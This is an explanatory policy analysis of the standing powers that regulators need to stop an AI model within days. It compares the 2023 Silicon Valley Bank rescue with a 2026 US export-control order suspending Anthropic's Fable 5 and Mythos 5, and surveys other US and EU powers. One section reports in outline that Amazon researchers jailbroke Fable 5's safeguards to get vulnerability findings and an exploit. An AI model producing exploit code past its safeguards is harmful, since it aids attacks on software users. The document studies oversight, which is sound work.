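# Standing powers an AI regulator would need to act within days

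## What allowed bank regulators to act over a weekend

Governments sometimes need to intervene in a private company within days, before a legislature can pass a law or a court can hold a trial. Banking authorities can do this because they have standing powers, which are legal powers enacted before a crisis that officials can use immediately. Since 2023, lawmakers in several countries have asked whether public authorities should hold comparable powers over frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Several laws and bills define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 operations.

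An emergency order here means a binding order to restrict or stop an AI model that takes effect before any full hearing or trial. Whether an official could issue one sensibly depends partly on the law and partly on people, information and funds that nobody can assemble in a weekend. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a useful benchmark. American officials closed the bank on a Friday and reopened its business on the Monday with every depositor protected. The agencies have since released the memoranda, letters and meeting transcript.

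### The run and the closure

A bank keeps only part of its deposits as cash and lends or invests the rest. If too many depositors withdraw at once, it runs out of cash, even if its assets might eventually have covered everyone. The United States limits the damage through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), an independent agency that insures deposits up to $250,000. Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for start-ups and their investors, had about $209 billion in assets. The insurance gave it little protection because 88 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

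On Wednesday 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion to cover a decline in deposits. Its chief executive urged clients to "stay calm". This sped up the withdrawals, the FDIC official Tetrick (2023) told his agency's board four days later in *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*. By the end of Thursday, customers had withdrawn $42 billion, according to the local news report *Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (My Central Oregon). That was nearly a quarter of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2022. Deposit insurance already existed, and the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank and was the bank's main federal supervisor, already had a team of examiners dedicated to it.

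On Friday 10 March California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, the agent that winds up a failed bank's affairs. In the United States the FDIC takes control of a failed bank and handles the failure through an administrative process, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) explains, whereas other companies go through bankruptcy. The same day, the FDIC created a new institution, the Deposit Insurance National Bank of Santa Clara, moved all the insured deposits into it and promised access by Monday morning (FDIC 2023). The law already gave the state authority to close a bank and the FDIC authority to take one over.

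This ordinary procedure did not cover most of the deposits. Since 1991 the law has required the FDIC to choose whichever method costs its insurance fund least, and the FDIC may not protect uninsured depositors if doing so would increase the fund's losses. Depositors at other banks could see that they faced the same risk. First Republic, another California bank, lost about $25 billion in deposits on Friday alone, and shares in the holding company of New York's Signature Bank fell by 23 percent.

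### Sunday's votes

Supervisors spent the weekend finding out how far the run had spread. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, reports that the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a third federal bank supervisor, obtained real-time figures on deposit outflows and liquidity (cash and assets that can quickly be turned into cash) from the banks they supervised. FDIC examiners stayed in frequent contact with the banks they thought most exposed and collected new data on their securities and uninsured deposits. On Saturday the FDIC cut Signature Bank's overall rating from 2 to 5, the worst grade, according to an earlier GAO report. Treasury staff had to rely more on public filings and on conversations with asset managers, representatives of the venture capital industry and the supervisors, who told them that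 depositors were running on additional banks.

Regulators could legally bypass the least-cost rule through the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC exceed its normal limits to protect financial stability. Congress created both the rule and the exception in a 1991 law. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend using the exception to the Treasury Secretary in writing. The Secretary, in consultation with the President, must then determine that following the least-cost rule would seriously harm the economy or the stability of the financial system, and that the proposed action would prevent or reduce that harm.

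There is no hearing before the decision, and most of the safeguards apply afterward. The Secretary must document the determination and notify Congress within three days, GAO must review it, and the FDIC must recover any loss through a special levy on banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has added a requirement since 2023 that the failed bank's regulator report to Congress on how it supervised the bank.

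On Sunday 12 March, the FDIC's documented steps took less than an hour. Its lawyers signed the staff memorandum at 4:49 and 4:51 p.m., and the board met on the record from 5:03 to 5:17 (FDIC, *Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2023). Staff described two troubled banks, set out how they would run them after a closure and explained the exception. None of the five directors asked a question, and two of them were attending their first meeting. An official certified a copy of the resolution at 5:30. The FDIC's chairman, Gruenberg, sent the unanimous recommendation to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen (Gruenberg, *Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023). The Federal Reserve's chair, Powell (2023), reported that his own board had also voted unanimously for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature, which New York's regulator closed that day.

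GAO puts the whole decision process at roughly two days, not fourteen minutes, and the directors had been able to read the papers beforehand. Tetrick had also written in the memorandum that the Federal Reserve and the Secretary expected to do the same, so the votes formalized what the agencies had largely settled among themselves. The resolution also covered First Republic in case California closed the bank that Sunday, but California did not.

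### The lending facility and the reopening

On Sunday, the Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC promised the depositors of both failed banks all of their money (*Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023). The guarantee did not protect shareholders or certain unsecured creditors, and the banks' senior managers lost their jobs. It also did not directly help banks that were still open and losing deposits, so the Federal Reserve used a different law to help them.

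Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932 and rewrote much of it in 2010. The section lets the Federal Reserve make emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of the Board vote in favour and the Treasury Secretary approves beforehand. The loans must be made through a programme with broad eligibility, so the Board cannot set one up to save a single company. Insolvent borrowers may not take part, the collateral must be enough to protect taxpayers from losses, and the Board must report to Congress within seven days.

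The Board authorised the Bank Term Funding Program under this section on the same Sunday, offering banks loans of up to a year against government-backed securities. Many banks had bought such securities when interest rates were lower and would have lost money by selling them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) and Other Federal Reserve Support*, the Federal Reserve solved this by accepting the securities at face value instead of market value. To cover possible losses, the Treasury pledged $25 billion from its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve originally created in the 1930s to steady the dollar's exchange rate. The programme stopped lending in March 2024, and the Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) records no losses.

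On Sunday and Monday the FDIC moved all deposits at both banks, insured and uninsured, into bridge banks, which are temporary banks that carry on a failed bank's business until a permanent solution is ready. It estimated that it moved $119 billion from Silicon Valley Bank and $88.6 billion from Signature. Depositors had access to their money on Monday 13 March. The move replaced Friday's plan, which had covered only insured deposits. To make the change, the FDIC needed a legal form for a temporary bank, staff who could install new management, and an insurance fund that could bear the loss and collect from the industry later. The FDIC puts the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at $16.7 billion and levied a charge on 110 banks to recover it.

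The weekend is strong evidence that the agencies could act quickly, but weaker evidence that they were right to do so. Outflows from banks below the 25 largest slowed in the following week and stabilised the week after that. GAO thinks the action likely helped, but concedes that nobody can tell how the figures would have moved without it. The Congressional Research Service is more sceptical. It says that two mid-sized failures posed little risk in isolation, that other banks might have fended off the pressure on their own, and that officials with broad discretion may have "itchy trigger fingers". Large depositors have also learned that they can worry less about where they put their money.

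### Five preconditions

The case yields five preconditions for acting within days. One is a standing power, which means the law must already settle who may act, what they must find first, and what they may then do. The steps in between must also take no more than days.

Embedded supervisors also help a regulator act quickly. An embedded supervisor is an official or licensed outsider who works continuously inside a firm, has access to its staff and records, and reports to the regulator. The closest equivalent in banking is a dedicated examination team. Examiners who have spent months learning how a bank normally operates can tell what unusual activity means in a crisis. Annual inspections and firms' reports on themselves do not count as embedded supervision.

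Working contacts are people in firms and other agencies whom the regulator can reach at any hour and who have a lawful way to pass on confidential information. Unlike a firm questioned by its supervisor, a contact can decline to answer. Contacts may also work outside the regulated firms. The venture capital association that met Treasury staff was one such contact. So were the officials at three other agencies who reviewed the FDIC lawyers' papers before the board met and whose changes the lawyers incorporated.

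Technical staff are specialists, employed or contracted by the regulator, who can judge the evidence without relying on the firm's account of it and can then carry out the decision. In March 2023, regulators needed staff to turn withdrawal figures into the finding that the statute requires, and to run two banks on Monday. Gruenberg closed Sunday's meeting by thanking "a lot of tired staff members". The FDIC employed a senior official, Tetrick, as Deputy Director, Resolution Readiness, to prepare for bank failures before they happened.

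Money means funds that the regulator can spend immediately, without a new appropriation from the legislature. It has to cover the regulator's own work and any costs to others from the intervention that the law makes a public responsibility. In March 2023, the costs to others were much larger than the cost of the regulators' own work.

### What does not count as a standing power

Officials without a suitable law may improvise by arguing that an old statute, written for other circumstances, also covers the emergency. American officials did this repeatedly in the financial crisis of 2008. Sastry (2018) notes that the powers in section 13(3) had by then gone unused for more than seven decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* calls it an "obscure provision", which the central bank used, among other things, for tailored help to four firms (AIG, Bear Stearns, Citigroup and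 Bank of America). Officials also repurposed the systemic risk exception. Congress had meant it for winding up failed banks, yet none of its first five uses, all in 2008 and 2009, involved a bank in receivership, and two of them supported programmes open to healthy banks.

Improvisation let officials provide assistance quickly in 2008, but it left uncertainty about how far their statutory powers extended. Congress reacted in 2010 by limiting the systemic risk exception to receiverships and section 13(3) to broad programmes approved by the Treasury. By 2023, officials were using both provisions in the kind of situation the texts described. A provision that officials improvise with in one crisis can therefore become a standing power by the next. Officials still relied on a broad reading of the law in 2023 for the pledge from the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

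A voluntary agreement can also be fast, but the firms decide whether it happens. On 16 March 2023, eleven banks deposited $30 billion in First Republic to steady it. The OCC's *Joint Statement by the Department of the Treasury, Federal Reserve, FDIC* (2023) called this "most welcome", but the regulators had no power to order it. First Republic still failed on 1 May.

Some powers are explicit in law but take months to use. The statute requires the FDIC's special levy, for example, but the FDIC had to write a rule first and published the final version on 29 November 2023, more than eight months after the rescue. The delay did little harm because the insurance fund could pay in the meantime. But if a power to stop a dangerous activity took eight months to use, the activity would continue throughout that time.

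### Why a regulator can have one and lack the rest

The five preconditions arise in different ways and take different amounts of time to establish. A legislature can create a power in one vote. Recruiting examiners and giving them time to learn a firm takes years. Contacts form through repeated dealings, and money requires an appropriation or a levy. In March 2023 no single agency held all five. The states could close the banks, the FDIC had the insurance fund and the staff to run a failed bank, the Federal Reserve had the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank and the power to lend, and the Treasury Secretary made the final decision on the systemic risk exception.

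Bank regulators have also had some of these preconditions without others. On Friday evening the FDIC had money but no authority to spend it on uninsured depositors, because the law forbade that without the exception. The Federal Reserve rarely used its Section 13(3) power for seven decades. Examiners had found weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before the run but had not forced the bank to fix them. An official who has the power to act but lacks supervisors or technical staff must either rely on the firm's word or wait for better information. If the official has supervisors but lacks the power, they can see a disaster developing and be unable to stop it.

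### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A bank rescue supplies money to keep a firm in business, while an intervention in AI would usually stop something, such as a release, a training run or a company's use of its own model. Depositors had every reason to welcome the guarantee, but a stop order would hurt the developer and customers who depend on the model, giving them reason to fight the finding behind it. That finding would therefore probably need firmer support than the one the FDIC's board approved without a question. An AI regulator would need money less for compensation than for specialists and the computing power to run tests. Bank officials could also count the deposits leaving and compare them with the remaining cash, whereas nobody has an equally settled measure of how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe. In 2023 they also had the time from Friday evening to Monday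 morning, when markets were shut, but AI models run through the weekend. Friday's closure, when a state authority ended a company's business on a finding about its condition, is a closer parallel to an AI intervention than Sunday's better-known guarantee.

### Three public bodies for AI

Three public bodies come closest to having the role in AI that supervisors have in banking. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

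The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier AI models, some before release, and publishes research on their risks. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

The EU AI Office is the department of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's 2024 AI Act. Its job includes enforcing the act against developers, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI was founded to do.

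## What the US government can order today

CAISI only tests models, but its parent, the Commerce Department, also controls exports. In June 2026 the department used that power against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. Both went offline worldwide three days after their release. This is the only time the US government has stopped a released frontier model within days.

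### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with hacking.

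Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

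At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time allowed for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. The requirement would last until the Commerce Department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a republished news item.

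Two weeks of daily talks followed. On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote again, citing "significant progress", as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained restricted. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

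On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, based on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that an item ends up with people who should not have it (announcement in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. Nobody outside the talks can tell which concession was decisive. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, a July Congressional Research Service report notes that some analysts thought the reversal lacked transparency.

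### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule, and exporters then apply for licences.

A faster route is an is-informed letter, a private letter in which the department tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a broader public rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. In practice, the licence requirement works as a ban until the department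 grants a licence or withdraws the requirement.

BIS can send a letter without proposing a rule, inviting public comment or holding a hearing, because the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but a letter does not need their formal approval. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global (2026)).

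This procedure is much lighter than the one for the 2023 bank rescue, which needed approval from two boards and the Treasury Secretary. The Anthropic letter needed one signature, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, the government had still given no official explanation, as Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post*.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. A regulation, section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, a provision of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

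### The government's evidence

Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by the evening of 12 June the government had given only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks one specific behaviour. Anthropic wrote that this technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, one that would unlock a wide range of behaviours.

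Anthropic then tested other models on the same work. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts supported part of its case. More than 80 security executives and specialists asked Lutnick to lift the controls. They agreed that models of this class can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, but argued that these abilities are far from unique, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

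Sacks described the danger as much more serious, saying that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Export lawyers at Mayer Brown doubt much of the order's legal basis, but they think the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual ground for fearing foreign military-intelligence use (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)).

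Neither side disputes that Mythos 5 would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Anthropic claims that the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The two sides disagree about whether the Amazon technique gave Fable 5's users any of those abilities. The published tests support Anthropic's position, but they are its own tests, and the government has not offered a comparable set.

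### Kessler's defence and the objections in Congress

In July Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Jayapal also asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler answered that this was the job of another part of the department and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Kessler, but CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, so the two accounts do not strictly contradict each other.

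On 18 June, before the hearing, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the worrying capability existed in other public models, who had evaluated it, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. They also pointed out that section 4817 requires an interagency process and public notice for identifying an emerging technology, and asked whether Commerce had met those requirements. Kessler's testimony establishes that there was no interagency review, but not whether the second legal ground, the regulation on military intelligence, made one unnecessary.

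At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticised the growing use of private letters to individual companies rather than transparent rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

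Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and that this order fell short. It also warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, nearly all new releases would halt, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

### Whether access to a model is an export

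The most important legal objection for future cases concerns the word "export". Fable 5's customers send text over the internet and receive text back. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model and would let someone else run it, never leave the company's servers.

BIS had previously treated this kind of access as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Congress would have little reason to consider such a bill if BIS already had the power.

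The government's position is no easier when the foreign user is inside the United States. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 BIS excluded merely potential access from the meaning of "release", because such access does not reveal the underlying technology.

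Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. According to the essay, this argument is weak because the regulations already deal with a similar situation. They do not treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

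Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory would avoid the problem of access, because the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to build. Under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers in order to defend a complete ban.

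The order's breadth is another weakness. The military-intelligence regulation covers a specific set of countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent".

Anthropic never asked a court to decide any of these points, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so there was little left for a court to block.

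The June letter therefore resembles the improvisations of 2008 more than the bank rescue of 2023. BIS had a standing power to send such letters and had used it many times, but applying it to people chatting with an AI model was new. The government got what it wanted mainly because Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated.

### Training runs and internal use

Even on the government's reading of the law, the power applies only when a foreigner or a foreign destination is involved. BIS could not require a licence for a dangerous training run in an American data centre if everyone with access were a US citizen or permanent resident and the model stayed there, because there would be no export. The same is true when a developer uses its own model internally, including for AI research. Lutnick's letters also mention "in-country transfer", but the term refers to moving an item within a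 single foreign country, so it does not cover use within the US.

A letter could still make such work harder. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and the regulations apply to them most clearly when they handle the weights directly. BIS could bar those people from a project while their American colleagues continued, as the June order did to Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks. Rozenshtein points out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. BIS would have a stronger case if the developer wanted to send the weights to a data centre abroad, which is an export in the ordinary sense.

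The same letter would also achieve less next time than it did in the June shutdown. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that during the suspension the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer with working nationality checks could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans. Blocking only foreigners might be enough if the worry is a foreign intelligence service, but not if the model is dangerous whoever uses it or might cause harm without anyone asking it to.

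A letter would be even weaker against a model whose weights the developer has already published. The export regulations make an exception for widely available software, and BIS cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A Chinese developer working in China would also have no American licence that could be revoked.

### Sanctions and emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, allows the President to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, but can declare the emergency and sign the order on the same day.

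This law suits AI models better than the export rules do in one respect. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, so it would not have to argue that using a model remotely amounts to exporting it. But the law's Berman Amendment forbids the President to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, as Legion claimed in its complaint. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that this route would be even shakier than the one Commerce took.

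A domestic training run would be harder to reach. The government might cite a developer's foreign investors or customers as a foreign interest, but it would also have to show that the threat came substantially from abroad. The risk of an accident at a data centre in Texas would not obviously qualify.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 looks more promising for domestic cases because it does not depend on exports or foreigners. Its main purpose is to get things made. The President can require companies to accept government contracts and fulfil them ahead of other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Such orders can take effect quickly. During the June dispute, President Trump declined to rule out using the act against Anthropic but doubted he would need to, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, which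 relayed a Reuters report.

The government could use the act to claim a developer's computing capacity for defence work, which might delay a training run as a side effect. An order whose real purpose was to stop the run would be easier to challenge, because the developer could argue that a law for directing production towards defence does not authorise a safety ban. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. Finding that a model is dangerous would not establish either point. No court has ruled on an attempt to stop an AI model under the act.

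### Supply-chain rules and the blacklisting of Anthropic

Executive Order 13873, issued in 2019, declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in technology linked to those adversaries. The order deals mainly with what comes into the country, so it fits a Chinese model sold in the United States much better than an American one. To use it against Anthropic or OpenAI, officials would have to identify a foreign adversary behind the technology, and a court could reject the prohibition if they could not.

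The procedure is also slower than an is-informed letter, because Commerce's rules normally give affected parties 30 days to respond to an initial finding. In October 2025 the chairmen of four congressional committees asked for action under these powers on sectors such as chipmaking equipment and subsea cables. At the July hearing a Republican member was still pressing Kessler on why BIS had not acted.

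A supply-chain-risk designation applies to the government's own purchasing. The Pentagon used one against Anthropic in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. On 5 March Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed receiving the letter about the designation, which reportedly took effect immediately (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, announced that it was removing Anthropic from its main contract schedule.

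The designation came about as fast as the June letter, but it did not cut off access to Claude for anyone outside government contracting. Anthropic argues that the statute covers only a contractor's Defense Department contracts, not its other business. Legis1, a legislative news service, describes that question as unresolved. Even with the designation in place, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so a designation like this cannot do the job of an emergency order.

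Anthropic has also challenged the designation in court. It filed two lawsuits, claiming that the administration had violated its First Amendment right to free speech and exceeded its authority under the supply-chain law (Michigan Public (2026)). A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, but a panel of the appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. The dispute could reach the Supreme Court. Orders issued under other powers could face the same free-speech claim, because any developer that has publicly criticised the government could argue that an order against its model was retaliation. Several commentators suggested that the June letter, which came three months after the designation and named only Anthropic, might have been retaliatory.

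### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", and gave the National Security Agency the final say. Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days. Trump withdrew it in May, reportedly because he feared it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones.

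The order binds federal agencies but not developers, so an official could not cite it as authority to stop a release. Under section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorising any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Agencies must meet deadlines and strengthen their own cyber defences. The order also tells prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new offence.

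Developers may still feel that they have little choice. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler did not claim the power to do so, but said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed outside the framework. OpenAI had already complied with a government request to limit a release. On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, it restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company called this a short-term step and, according to Axios, considered such reviews unsustainable.

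An informal request of this kind can take effect within a day, as fast as any statute allows. But it depends on the developer's consent, and the threat behind it is only as strong as the export power. A developer that did not plan to release its model and used it only with American staff would have much less to fear from BIS.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows an executive order issued five days earlier requiring agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents where the law permits. The Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).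 It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Super Intelligence Force's main assignment is to report within 120 days, which would fall in early February 2027, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role. It will also look at how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and at how the government could respond better with the authorities it already has (STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026)). According to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator. The announcement gave it no power to issue orders to companies, and a President cannot create that power by setting up a task force, because authority over private firms has to come from a statute or the Constitution.

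The Force could still speed up a decision by bringing together officials who hold their own legal powers. Besides Clayton, Trump named the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office as its leaders. He named no one from the Commerce Department, which sent the only order that has taken a frontier model offline.

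## What the EU, the UK, China and US states can order today

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market and impose fines. Legislators wrote the act with AI models in mind, so the Commission does not have to argue that talking to a chatbot is an export, as the US Commerce Department did in June. British ministers and the Chinese authorities would have to rely on broader emergency or internet laws. Officials in California, New York and Illinois have no power of their own to stop a model.

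### The EU's powers, article by article

Developers' duties under the act began a year before the Commission could enforce them. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This later date matters less every month because developers replace their leading models quickly.

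A case can begin with a warning from the panel of 60 independent experts who advise the EU AI Office, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems to belong to the AI Act's class of models with systemic risk, whose providers have stricter duties. The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold common in American bills.

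A majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. The Commission can use its other powers without an alert.

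Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission chooses the deadline, and the article sets no minimum response time.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then demand access to the model and its source code. Under a procedural regulation from July 2026, this access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so the developer cannot watch the tests. It may keep a standing list of outside experts and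 appoint them without a new selection procedure.

The European Commission has the strongest power, under Article 93 of the AI Act. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has already raised a serious and substantiated concern. The text does not attach that condition to a withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the harsher step. A developer could still argue that withdrawing a model nobody has evaluated is neither necessary nor appropriate.

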